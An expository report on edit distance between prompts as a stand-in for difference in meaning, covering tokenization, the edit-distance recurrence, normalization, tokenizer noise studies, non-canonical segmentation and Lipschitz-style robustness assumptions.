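# Edit distance as a measure of how far apart two prompts are in meaning

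## What is being measured, and why a count of edits stands in for meaning

Edit distance is a count of the changes it takes to turn one text into another. Researchers who study the robustness of language models (how well a model's answers hold up when somebody alters the input) often use this count as a stand-in for a different quantity, namely how far two inputs differ in meaning. The two quantities can come apart even in very short texts. Take three instructions that a person might give to an AI system with access to a disk:

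- delete the old files
- do not delete the old files
- remove files that are out of date

Almost any reader would say that "delete the old files" means roughly the same as "remove files that are out of date" and the opposite of "do not delete the old files". A count of edits puts the opposite request closer, because adding "do not" takes two word edits while getting to the reworded request takes seven. Even the reworded request isn't an exact match, since a ten-year-old tax return can be old without being out of date. Whether two prompts have the "same meaning" therefore depends on what somebody needs the text for.

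### Prompts, tokens and edits

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines a prompt as any input that guides the output of a generative AI model. This includes images and sound as well as text, but edit distance here concerns only text. Many prompts come from a template, a fixed text with a slot in it. The survey's example is "Classify the tweet as positive or negative:", followed by the tweet to be classified. Two prompts from this template share the fixed wording, so any edits between them fall inside the tweet.

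A language model receives a prompt as a sequence of token numbers. A program called a tokenizer produces this sequence by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain with the toy text "set new new renew reset renew". The procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often (here "n" and "e"), merges the pair into a new unit, and counts again. It then merges "ne" with "w", and soon afterwards forms the prefix "re". Building a real tokenizer involves repeating this tens of thousands of times over a very large sample of text.

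Common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into pieces. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has about 200,000 entries, most English words are one token, usually including the space before them. Jurafsky and Martin note that "anyhow" is one token in the middle of a sentence but two, "Any" and "how", at the start. Their 16-word Spanish recipe sentence takes 33 tokens, while its 14-word English translation takes 18. The procedure merges tokens by frequency alone, so a token may coincide with a unit of meaning but doesn't have to.

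The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of single-unit insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in nearly the same words and gives "edit distance" as another name for it. With letters as the units, Jurafsky and Martin turn "intention" into "execution" in five steps: deleting the "i", replacing "n" with "e", replacing "t" with "x", inserting a "c", and replacing the next "n" with "u". When the units are tokens, each step inserts, deletes or replaces a whole token. In this report, "edit distance" without further qualification means the distance counted in tokens.

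### A measure from the theory of faulty channels

Vladimir Levenshtein, a Soviet mathematician, was not thinking about language at all. Levenshtein (1965), in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*, dealt with strings of zeros and ones that pass through an unreliable channel. Richard Hamming had already worked out how to correct digits that arrive flipped, as Berger, Waterman and Yu (2020), in *Levenshtein Distance, Sequence Comparison and Biological Database Search*, recount. Levenshtein added digits that drop out and digits that creep in. (The "reversals" of the English title are a small trap. Berger and colleagues take them to be swaps of neighbouring symbols, but the Russian original, *Двоичные коды с исправлением выпадений, вставок и замещений символов* (1965), has "substitutions" there and lists them as 0 becoming 1 and 1 becoming 0. Swapping two different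 neighbours therefore costs two edits.)

A code is a set of agreed strings, one for each possible message. The paper's central fact about the distance is that a code can correct up to *s* errors exactly when any two of its strings are more than 2*s* edits apart. If a garbled string were within *s* edits of two different code strings, one could be turned into the other by way of the garbled string in at most 2*s* edits, which the spacing rules out. If the code strings are 000 and 111, which are three edits apart, a receiver who gets 010 or 00 can restore 000, provided that the channel made only one error.

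So a small distance does carry information about the message in this setting, because an engineer spaced the code strings far enough apart that any string close to one can count as a damaged copy of it. English sentences aren't spaced this way. "Do not delete the old files" is only two tokens away from "delete the old files" but means the opposite.

Other fields adopted the measure, mostly where the differences themselves arise through edits. Mutations substitute, insert and delete single letters of DNA, and Berger and colleagues call the distance a good proxy for such local changes. Even so, biologists prefer a version that counts common substitutions less than uncommon ones, and they separately handle the rarer events that move or copy long stretches. In speech recognition, the word error rate counts the edits between a machine's transcript and a correct one, and each edit is roughly one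 word that the machine got wrong.

Changes in meaning don't come from a comparable process. A writer can reverse an instruction by adding "not", but may rewrite the whole sentence just to give the same instruction in a friendlier tone. Using an edit count to measure meaning therefore needs a separate argument, and some papers that use the count don't attempt one. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025), for example, uses the distance only as a measure of syntactic similarity.

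### Four readings of semantic distance

"Semantic distance" is how far two texts differ in meaning. This becomes a definition only once we specify what counts as a difference. Four answers matter for prompts.

One way to compare the meanings of two prompts is to ask whether they have the same true label, meaning the answer that a competent reader would call correct. This test is all-or-nothing, and its result depends on the task. Changing "a good film" to "a great film" in a tweet doesn't change the label "positive", but it could change the correct answer if the task were to guess how many stars the writer gave. In the tax return example, whether the correct answer changes depends on what is on the disk, because that determines whether "old" and "out of date" pick out the same files.

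One can instead ask people to rate how similar the two texts are, which gives a graded score. Datasets for the task of semantic textual similarity typically average several people's ratings of each sentence pair, on a scale from 0 to 5. These ratings need not reflect whether two prompts have the same correct answer. Raters may well give "delete the old files" and "do not delete the old files" a middling score because both are about deleting the same files, even though obeying one means disobeying the other.

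A third option hands the comparison to a machine. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, that a trained model computes for a text, and one can treat it as the text's position in a space. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), an influential method of this kind, aims to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The common score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

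cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine similarity of two sentences equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction and 0 when the lists are at right angles. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives an example in which "The weather is cold today" scores as close to "It is freezing today" and far from "A dog is sleeping on the sofa". The numbers are simplified for illustration, so they show how the score should behave but are not evidence that it does. Turning the first weather sentence into the second takes three word edits, although the first has only five words.

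Finally, one can give both prompts to a language model and measure how much the probabilities of its possible outputs change. Suppose a model runs the delete command with probability 0.95 when given "delete the old files" and 0.10 when given "do not delete the old files". If the only two outcomes are running the command and not running it, the total variation distance between the two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences) is 0.85. For a worse model that is mostly insensitive to the word "not", the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90. The distance would then be only 0.05, although the meanings of the two prompts have not changed.

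Output shift describes the model, not the text. It changes when a developer retrains the model, and two models can give quite different values for the same pair of prompts. Output shift is what robustness research studies, so it is a poor choice for defining which prompts ought to get the same answer. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports a related result about a model's internal states. Edits that changed the meaning moved these states more than superficial control edits did, but rewrites that kept the meaning also moved them strongly, in some cases by more than the meaning-changing edits. The paper warns that its edits mix changes of content with changes of surface form, so the comparison doesn't isolate meaning. The result is still a reason not to read a large movement inside a model as a large difference between two texts.

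### How far the readings agree

Researchers often have several of these scores for the same texts, and the scores only partly agree. *perturber* (2026), a tool that alters questions while trying to keep their meaning, used a judge to decide whether each altered question was still the same question. The judge's same-meaning rate had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.57 with embedding cosine, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Its correlation with edit distance was −0.37, so more edits went with a somewhat lower rate. The paper calls this "nearly orthogonal", which seems a bit strong for −0.37. But the alterations were all meant to be harmless, so they probably included few pairs like "delete" and "do not delete". Edit distance could do worse on a test that included such pairs.

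*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, ran into the same problem with small edits. In its control datasets, the models' rewrites differed from the originals by only a few words, which the paper says gives limited insight into whether the meaning survived. Some edits replaced "is" with a word like "may" or "might", a single substitution that turns an assertion into a guess. Replacing "fits" with "appears to be consistent with" softens a claim in much the same way but takes five edits. The study added embedding cosine as a second measure. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) went further and combined four quantities into one score of semantic shift: two distances between embeddings, a measure of overlap, and a classifier's estimate that one text fails to follow from the other. All four come from automatic tools, and the weights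 (0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.40) make it hard to relate a given total to a correct answer or a reader's judgment.

### The appeal of the plain count

People use edit distance because it is quick to compute and needs no annotator or trained model. The standard procedure takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths, so two prompts of 100 tokens need about 10,000 small steps. The result is deterministic, and anyone with the same tokenizer will get the same number years later, whereas an embedding score may change with the next version of the embedding model. Edit distance is also symmetric, because an insertion in one direction is a deletion in the other.

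Cheapness alone is a weaker argument than it once was. *Sentence-BERT* cut the time to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from 65 hours, with the older BERT model, to about five seconds. Independence from any model seems to me the better argument, if "better" means harder to replace, and

*perturber* reports edit distance beside a judge's verdict on whether two questions mean the same thing. A verdict that they do tells us little if the questions are worded almost identically. Edit distance is useful here because it shows how much the wording changed without tracking meaning. For the tool's heavier rewrites, the median distance reached 0.52, expressed as a fraction, and the judge still accepted most of them.

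The drawback of this simplicity is that every edit counts the same. *Semantically-informed distance and similarity measures for paraphrase plagiarism identification* (2018) proposed giving less weight to replacing a word with a related one, such as "question" with "query". That brings some meaning back into the count, but it requires a dictionary or a trained model to decide which words are related, which the plain count doesn't need.

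### What people use it for

Four uses come up again and again:

- An attack budget caps how many edits an adversary may make to a text while trying to change a model's answer; *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, lists edit distance and the plain number of changes among the ways to measure the size of such an alteration.
- A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's output stays the same for every text within a stated number of edits.
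- Authors of contrast or counterfactual examples use the distance to show that two texts with different correct answers are close in wording, and *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) does something similar, counting characters, for the paired candidate solutions in its benchmark.
- Near-duplicate filters look for texts that are almost copies of each other, often after dividing the distance by the length of the longer text, a normalization that *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) takes from Lee and colleagues (2021).

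These uses conflict. Someone who sets an attack budget usually hopes that a small distance means the correct answer has not changed, but someone who writes counterfactual pairs relies on small edits that do change it.

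## Counting edits over tokens

Attack budgets and counterfactual pairs both depend on the fewest edits between two texts. Trying every possible series of edits would take far too long, so the standard procedure finds the answer for the opening words of the two texts and extends it one word at a time. It is usually called the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, after a 1974 paper, although several people had discovered it earlier, including Taras Vintsyuk in 1968.

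### Filling the table

Call the two sequences *a* and *b*, and let D(i, j) be the distance between the first *i* tokens of *a* and the first *j* tokens of *b*. Getting from *i* tokens to an empty sequence takes *i* deletions, and building *j* tokens from nothing takes *j* insertions:

D(i, 0) = i  and  D(0, j) = j

Every other value D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers, each computed from a neighbouring value:

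- D(i−1, j) + 1, for deleting the last token of *a*
- D(i, j−1) + 1, for inserting the last token of *b*
- D(i−1, j−1) + *c*, for pairing these two tokens

Here *c* is 0 if the *i*-th token of *a* and the *j*-th token of *b* are the same, and 1 if they differ, so pairing them counts as no edit if they match and one substitution if they don't.

The table below uses words as tokens, with "delete the old files" down the side and "do not delete the old files" along the top. The route with the fewest edits is in bold.

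| | (empty) | do | not | delete | the | old | files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | **0** | **1** | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| delete | 1 | 1 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| the | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| old | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **2** | 3 |
| files | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | **2** |

The route starts with two insertions in the top row, "do" and "not", and then runs down the diagonal with no further edits because the remaining four words match. The distance is the number in the bottom right corner, 2.

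For "remove files that are out of date", the same procedure gives 7, by replacing all four words of "delete the old files" and inserting three more. The prompts share the word "files", but it comes last in one and second in the other. Keeping it would take eight edits, three to turn "delete the old" into "remove" and five to insert the words after "files".

Edit distance puts the opposite instruction as close to the original as its length allows, and the rewording, which means nearly the same thing, as far away as its length allows. The distance between two texts is at least the difference in their lengths, since only insertions and deletions change the length, and at most the length of the longer text, since one can always overwrite everything. "Do not delete the old files" is two words longer than the original and two edits away, which is the minimum. The rewording has seven words and is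 seven edits away, which is the maximum.

The table has (m + 1)(n + 1) cells, 35 in this case. A program only needs the previous row to compute the next one, so memory is rarely a problem even when time is. To check only whether two texts are within *k* edits of each other, the program can skip every cell more than *k* cells from the diagonal, because a route with at most *k* edits can't stray further than that. For two prompts of 10,000 tokens and a limit of five edits, it computes about 110,000 cells instead of 100 million.

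### What dividing by the length changes

The plain count is a metric in the mathematical sense. It is zero only for identical sequences, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality: going from *a* to *c* by way of *b* never takes fewer edits than the direct distance. Levenshtein's argument about code strings depended on this last property. (Schemes that charge different prices for different edits can lose one or more of these properties.)

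Raw edit counts are hard to compare across texts of different lengths, since two edits are a lot in a four-word prompt and very little in a page. Dividing by the length of the longer text, as near-duplicate filters often do, puts every value between 0 and 1. In the running example, the negated prompt scores 2/6, or 0.33, and the rewording scores 7/7, or 1.0, so the negated prompt still ranks as closer to the original.

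One side effect of dividing by length is that shared text lowers the normalized distance. If a template puts the same 94 words of background in front of all three prompts, the counts remain 2 and 7, but the normalized values fall to 0.02 and 0.07. A filter that treats any pair below 0.1 as near-duplicates would then discard either "delete the old files" or "do not delete the old files" as a copy of the other.

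Normalizing by length also breaks the triangle inequality. "Stop now" and "now stop" are two edits apart and two words long, so their normalized distance is 1.0. But each is one edit from the three-word text "stop now stop", a normalized distance of 0.33, so the two steps through that text add up to only 0.67. This matters little for a filter, but an argument that adds up distances along a chain of edits should use the plain count.

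### Characters, words or tokens

The recurrence works for any unit, but the choice of unit can change which of two edits counts as larger. The table below counts four changes in three ways. It assumes that each ordinary word is one token and that the tokenizer, like most current ones, has separate entries for a word with and without a leading space.

| Change | Characters | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
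| "now" becomes "not" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "start" becomes "begin" | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "young" becomes "youneg" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "do not" goes in front of "delete the old files" | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Characters are the natural unit for typing errors. They are a poor guide to meaning, even compared with other units for counting edits, because they put "now" one edit from "not" and "start" five edits from "begin". Words are closer to what a reader would call one change, but someone has to decide what counts as a word, which takes some thought for "don't" and much more for languages written without spaces. Tokens are what the model receives, so they suit statements about how a model behaves within a given number of edits, but the count then depends on the tokenizer.

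*Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) describes how vocabularies list a word such as "February" twice, with and without a leading space, under unrelated numbers. "Delete" at the start of a prompt and "delete" after "do not" can therefore be different tokens. When they are, the distance between the two prompts in the last row is 3 instead of 2, and the extra edit accounts only for a space.

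The "youneg" example comes from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025). The tokenizer has a single token for "young" but none for "youneg", so it splits the misspelled word into "you" and "neg". One stray letter therefore replaces one token and inserts another. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, has a similar case in which "doctor" is one token but "doctro" becomes "doc" and "tro". It also reports that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to suffer more from typos, since a tokenizer that already uses small pieces splits the misspelled word in much the same places as the correct one.

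The typo in "young" is one seventh the size of adding "do not" when measured in characters, and two thirds the size when measured in tokens. The two edits would be the same size in tokens if the leading space made no difference. Any reader would repair the typo without noticing, but the added words reverse the instruction.

### Equal noise rates, unequal token distances

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect on a larger scale. They damaged texts in two ways at the same nominal rate of 10%. Character noise replaced each character by a random one with probability 0.1, and word noise deleted each word with probability 0.1. They then took the Levenshtein distance between the clean and the damaged token sequences and divided it by the length of the clean one. (This is a different denominator from the one above, and values can exceed 1. It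 would turn the 0.33 and 1.0 of the running example into 0.5 and 1.75.)

| Tokenizer | Word noise | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The word column is about as expected, since deleting a tenth of the words deletes about a tenth of the tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. Character noise moves the token sequence six to ten times as far. Tao and colleagues attribute this to re-segmentation, in which a changed letter makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word differently, often into several unrelated pieces. They find that one character edit changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one word deletion changes 1.0 to 1.7.

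Re-segmentation can't be the whole explanation, though, because those figures differ by a factor of perhaps two or three. The rest arises because the two 10% rates measure different things, one the share of characters changed and the other the share of words. Under 10% character noise, a five-letter word stays intact only if all five letters do, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Character noise therefore damages about 41% of five-letter words, compared with 10% for word noise at the same nominal rate.

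A second experiment in the same paper helps separate the two influences by keeping the share of damaged characters fixed but concentrating the damage in unbroken blocks. The token distance was 0.73 of the length when single damaged characters were scattered through the text, and 0.36 when they were grouped in blocks of twelve. It fell by about half because the same number of damaged characters landed in fewer words.

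The paper mainly examines whether different models get worse in the same way as noise increases. They nearly do under word noise, but less so under character noise. Across nine sentence-embedding models, the curves of remaining quality varied by only 2.2% under word noise (the standard deviation across models as a share of the mean), compared with 14.2% under character noise. The difference was smaller across 18 language models, at 2.0% and 4.8%. Embedding models with the same tokenizer varied much less under character noise, by 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another, which supports the idea that the tokenizer causes a good part of the variation.

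Tao and colleagues found that, among edits that moved the token sequence equally far, a word edit displaced the model's representation of the text about three times as much as a character edit. Presumably a model can often recover a misspelled word from its pieces and its context, whereas a deleted word leaves no pieces to work from. Two edits of the same token distance can therefore differ greatly in their effect inside the model, apart from any difference in meaning. The word edits behind these figures were all deletions, so the figures don't measure the effect of replacing words, and the study did not test paraphrases.

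### One text, several token sequences

The distance between two token sequences can be positive even when their text is identical, unlike in the examples so far. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of a small vocabulary containing all single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". A tokenizer would normally encode "revolution" as one token, but "re" + "v" + "ol" + "ution" spells the same word, and so do its ten individual letters. This vocabulary allows nine segmentations of the word, and the number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

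The token edit distance from "revolution" as a single token to the same word split into four tokens is 4 (one substitution and three insertions). The distance to the word split into ten single-letter tokens is 10. All three versions spell the same text, so they have the same meaning under any definition based on the text.

An ordinary tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, which researchers call the canonical segmentation. If both prompts are tokenized this way with the same tokenizer, their distance is zero only when their text is identical. Other segmentations appear when someone prunes or replaces a tokenizer after training, when an attacker can feed token IDs directly to a model, and in text that models generate. Ayoobi and colleagues ran more than 11,000 trials in which they asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. In some trials, the model produced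 different tokens that spelled the same word, such as "un" + "bel" + "ievable" instead of the single token "unbelievable", which they call "phantom edits". For one model, about 72% of the phantom edits swapped one token for one other token, which they attribute mainly to duplicate entries with and without a leading space.

How well do models cope with segmentations they never saw in training? Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models the questions of 20 benchmarks, once in the canonical segmentation, once in a random finer one and once letter by letter. The share of the original performance that survived was:

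| Model | Random segmentation | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The first two models did remarkably well, considering that letter-by-letter input changes nearly every token. Models that had only been pretrained answered in garbled words such as "haviin". Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning. They argue that both kinds of model treat the odd segmentation as misspelled text, but a pretrained model continues in the same style, while a tuned one has learned to answer fluently however the question is written. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how Llama 2-7B rebuilds a word from its parts, using thousands of common words that researchers split on purpose, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble".

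Splitting the same text into different tokens can even improve a model's accuracy. The Llama-3.1 tokenizer splits 8492079913 into groups of three digits from the left, giving 849, 207, 991, 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079, 913, which matches the way people separate thousands. Both versions represent the same number, but they are four substitutions apart, the maximum for two sequences of four tokens. Switching to grouping from the right raised the model's accuracy on addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

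The good results are partly specific to English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the exercise in 27 languages. Under random segmentation, Llama-3.1-8B lost on average 23.7% of its usual performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Most of the loss remained when they used only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length, so the position of the cuts matters apart from its effect on sequence length.

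Steger and colleagues report much heavier losses. They fine-tuned a small Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, such as which of several words ends in "o". The model answered 94.0% correctly with canonical segmentation, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points with random segmentations of the same questions, even though every letter was unchanged. An adversarial search for the worst segmentation reduced accuracy to 6.1%. To limit these losses, they trained the model on many random segmentations of each example. The best version of this training nearly eliminated the loss on random segmentations, and one of the methods kept accuracy at 69.6% under the adversarial search.

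Oddly, Steger and colleagues cite *Broken Tokens?* as evidence that models are brittle, although that paper presents its results as a sign of robustness. A drop of 7 to 27% on random segmentations could support either description. The larger loss in the newer study probably has to do with the small model, the spelling questions and the fine-tuning on canonical text alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama without this fine-tuning, given only ten solved examples in its prompt, lost about 14 points on the same kind of question.

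The newer study's attack also uses a modified distance that counts insertions but not deletions. Splitting "revolution" into four pieces counts as 4, but rejoining them counts as only 1, so the distance is not symmetric. Using this distance, the paper proves that the output of a simplified single-layer transformer changes by at most a constant times √*k* on average when an attacker can choose any segmentation within distance *k*. The text's meaning stays the same under every segmentation, so the bound only describes changes in the output.

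### How many prompts lie one edit away

An edit ball is the set of all sequences within a given edit distance of a prompt. Its size is the number of sequences that a claim like "robust to one edit" would have to cover. An example is a prompt of *n* = 20 tokens with a vocabulary of *V* = 100,000 entries, half the size of GPT-4o's.

A substitution picks one of the 20 positions and puts one of the 99,999 other tokens there:

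n(V − 1) = 20 × 99,999 = 1,999,980

All of these results are different from one another, so there are about 2.0 million neighbours by substitution.

An insertion picks one of 21 gaps (before the first token, between two tokens, or after the last) and any of the 100,000 tokens, which makes 2,100,000 combinations. A few of them coincide. Inserting a second "old" just before "old" gives the same sequence as inserting it just after, and this happens once for each of the 20 tokens already in the prompt:

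(n + 1)V − n = 2,100,000 − 20 = 2,099,980

Deletions add at most 20 more, for a total of about 4.1 million sequences exactly one edit away. There are 190 ways to choose two of the 20 positions, so replacing both tokens gives 190 × 99,999², or about 1.9 trillion sequences, before counting any insertions. A machine that checked a million prompts per second would take about four seconds to check the one-edit sequences and 22 days to check the double substitutions.

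The same prompt has far fewer neighbours when edits are counted in characters. If it has 90 characters and the alphabet is the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, there are 90 × 94 = 8,460 neighbours by substitution. However, the 4.1 million token neighbours don't include all of the character neighbours. "Youneg" is one character edit away from "young" but two token edits away, so checking every token neighbour would miss this kind of typo.

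The token ball also contains sequences that nobody could produce by typing. Suppose a prompt contains the misspelling "youneg", tokenized as "you" + "neg", and an edit replaces "neg" with "ng". The result spells "young", but the tokenizer would encode that text as the single token "young". Only someone who can give the model token IDs directly could send it "you" + "ng".

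## The assumption that small edits make small changes in meaning

Nobody can read all 4.1 million one-edit neighbours of a 20-token prompt. Anyone who wants to treat them as nearly equivalent in meaning has to assume something about how much an edit can do. Written out, the usual assumption is

m(x, y) ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here *x* and *y* are two prompts, d(x, y) is the edit distance between them, and m(x, y) is their semantic distance under the researcher's chosen definition. The constant L is the same for every pair of prompts and limits how much each edit can change the meaning. For example, if *m* runs from 0 (same meaning) to 1 (as different as the scale allows) and L is 0.1, three edits can change the meaning by at most 0.3.

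Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz inequality, and in machine learning it usually concerns numerical inputs such as images. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, defines a network's Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs. Luo considers Levenshtein distance a "principled foundation" for extending the idea to language models because it is a metric. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, notes that its derivation doesn't require images, and that for text the guaranteed radius becomes a number of edits.

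The mathematics carries over to text, but the inequality is more informative for images. A pixel can change by a thousandth of its range, so the inequality forces changes in the output to shrink toward zero as changes in the input do. The smallest possible change to text is one edit, so the limit on how much the output can change never falls below its value for a single edit.

### Three claims that go by the same name

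People who say that small edits make small differences may mean any of these:

- The meaning claim is the inequality above: semantic distance grows at most in proportion to the number of edits.
- The label claim is that every text within *k* edits of a prompt has the same true label as the prompt.
- The model claim is that a model's output changes at most in proportion to the number of edits.

The meaning claim and the label claim are about language, so one could test them by asking readers, without running a model. The model claim is about one trained network, and a developer can make it true or false by retraining it.

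One of these claims can be true of a pair of prompts while another is false. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives the hypothetical task of telling Modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. Changing "a good film" to "a great film" alters the meaning slightly, but both phrases are positive. A model that deletes the files with probability 0.95 when told to and 0.90 when told not to satisfies the model claim very well for that pair, but it is faulty because its behavior should change much more when the instruction is reversed.

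Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, state the model claim precisely for text classifiers. They bound the margin, which is the score for one class minus the score for another, and they count edits in characters. They also call limits on Levenshtein distance "a good description of the perturbations a model should be robust to". The word "should" relies on the label claim, since a model ought to keep its answer only where the correct answer hasn't changed.

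*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026), a paper on choosing a model's next tokens, argues that small changes to the context shift the next-token probabilities only slightly, and offers "minor context edits or paraphrases" as support. The phrase groups minor edits, which are small in *d*, with paraphrases, which are small in *m*. The paper's validation experiment perturbs the next-token distribution directly and measures the effect on the likelihood of the continuation, so it doesn't test how far an edit to the context moves the distribution.

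### One edit fixes the constant

The smallest L that works over all token sequences is the largest change in meaning that any single edit can make, written M. The proof requires *m* to obey the triangle inequality, as edit distance does.

Suppose *x* and *y* are *k* edits apart. Then there is a chain of texts z₀, z₁, …, z_k that starts at *x*, ends at *y* and changes by one edit at each step. The triangle inequality gives

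m(x, y) ≤ m(z₀, z₁) + m(z₁, z₂) + … + m(z_{k−1}, z_k)

None of the *k* terms on the right exceeds M, so m(x, y) ≤ M · k = M · d(x, y), and L = M is large enough. Nothing smaller will do. For two texts one edit apart, the inequality reads m(x, y) ≤ L, so L must be at least as large as the change made by every single edit, including the largest. (If there is no largest change, M is the smallest number that none of them exceeds.)

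Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the same reasoning inside their classifier. Its first layer turns each character into a list of numbers, and they bound that layer's constant by the largest change that one character edit can cause. That edit is either inserting the character whose list has the largest magnitude or replacing one of the two characters whose lists are furthest apart with the other.

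Putting "never" in front of "delete the old files" is one insertion, ignoring leading spaces, and it reverses the instruction. Suppose *m* measures difference in meaning from 0 to 1 and counts a reversal as 1. One edit can then change *m* by its full range, so the edit distance *d* gives only the bound m(x, y) ≤ d(x, y). This bound is 1 for one edit and 7 for seven, but *m* never exceeds 1. Every pair of texts therefore satisfies it, and knowing the number of edits doesn't narrow down the change in meaning.

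Any *m* that never exceeds 1 satisfies the inequality with L = 1, even if its values are assigned at random, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart. Saying that meaning is Lipschitz in edit distance is therefore uninformative without a value for L. In general, the bound rules out some values of *m* only when the texts are fewer than 1/L edits apart. With L = 0.5, it does so only for single edits.

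*Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) acknowledges that the assumption fails for programs and formal mathematics, where a single token can make a correct text incorrect. It concludes that a yes-or-no verifier is not Lipschitz in token space. Strictly, such a verifier is Lipschitz with L = 1, but that constant is useless because it still allows one edit to change the verdict, which is presumably the paper's point. The paper then applies the assumption to embeddings instead, requiring the score to change by at most a constant times the distance between the two texts' average token embeddings.

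I'm not convinced that this helps much. If each token has a fixed embedding, replacing one token out of 200 moves the average embedding by only 1/200 of the distance between the old token's embedding and the new one's. For the score to fall from 1 to 0 over that move, the scorer's Lipschitz constant has to be at least 200 divided by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings, and this minimum grows with the length of the text. A scorer with a small constant can't lower the score enough to flag the error.

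*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about how the model computes its scores, contexts with close embeddings have close next-word distributions. Extending this result to edits would require a bound on how far one edit can move an embedding, and the constants in the two bounds would multiply.

### Strings that nobody would write

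The chain in the proof includes every text the edits produce. On the seven-edit route from "delete the old files" to "remove files that are out of date", two substitutions produce "remove files old files". For the proof to work, *m* has to give even this string a distance from its neighbours.

Definitions of semantic distance differ in whether they cover every string and obey the triangle inequality. An embedding model returns a vector for any string, and a language model returns output probabilities. True labels also cover every string if "no correct answer" counts as a label. Human ratings are more doubtful, since it is unclear how a rater should judge "remove files old files", and nothing guarantees that ratings obey the triangle inequality. Cosine distance between embeddings can also violate it. If three embeddings point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, 1 minus the cosine is 0.29 for each 45-degree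 step but 1 from the first to the last, which is more than the two steps combined. The angle itself obeys the inequality.

The upper half of the proof fails if the inequality is restricted to sensible prompts, because the shortest chain of edits between two sensible prompts may pass through prompts that aren't sensible. For example, "either approve or reject" becomes "neither approve nor reject" in two word substitutions, but a careful writer wouldn't produce either of the texts in between. Suppose no single edit between sensible prompts changed the meaning by more than 0.2, but these two prompts were 1 apart in meaning. Because they are two edits apart, L would have to be at least 0.5, even though 0.2 is enough for every single edit between sensible prompts. Counting only chains made up entirely of sensible prompts would repair the proof, but the resulting distance is much harder to compute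 and is undefined for pairs that no such chain connects.

The lower half still holds, and it is enough to undermine the bound. It doesn't require a chain or the triangle inequality, only one pair of prompts that are a single edit apart and opposite in meaning. "Delete the old files" and "never delete the old files" are such a pair, and both are sensible, so the bound fails even if we restrict the set to sensible prompts.

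### Weaker claims that could still be useful

A natural retreat is to give each prompt its own constant:

L_x = the largest value of m(x, y) / d(x, y) over all texts *y* other than *x*

When *m* is 0 for texts with the same true label and 1 otherwise, L_x is 1 divided by the distance from *x* to the nearest text with a different label. If that text is five edits away, L_x is 0.2 and any text within four edits of *x* has the same label as *x*. L_x is still 1 for "delete the old files", but it should be much smaller for a long review that praises a film in every sentence.

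Finding a text with a different label five edits away proves that L_x is at least 0.2. Failing to find a closer one does little to show that L_x is no larger, because somebody would have to rule out every text within four edits. Luo describes the same limitation for networks, where estimating a local constant from sampled gradients can give a tighter figure but no formal certificate.

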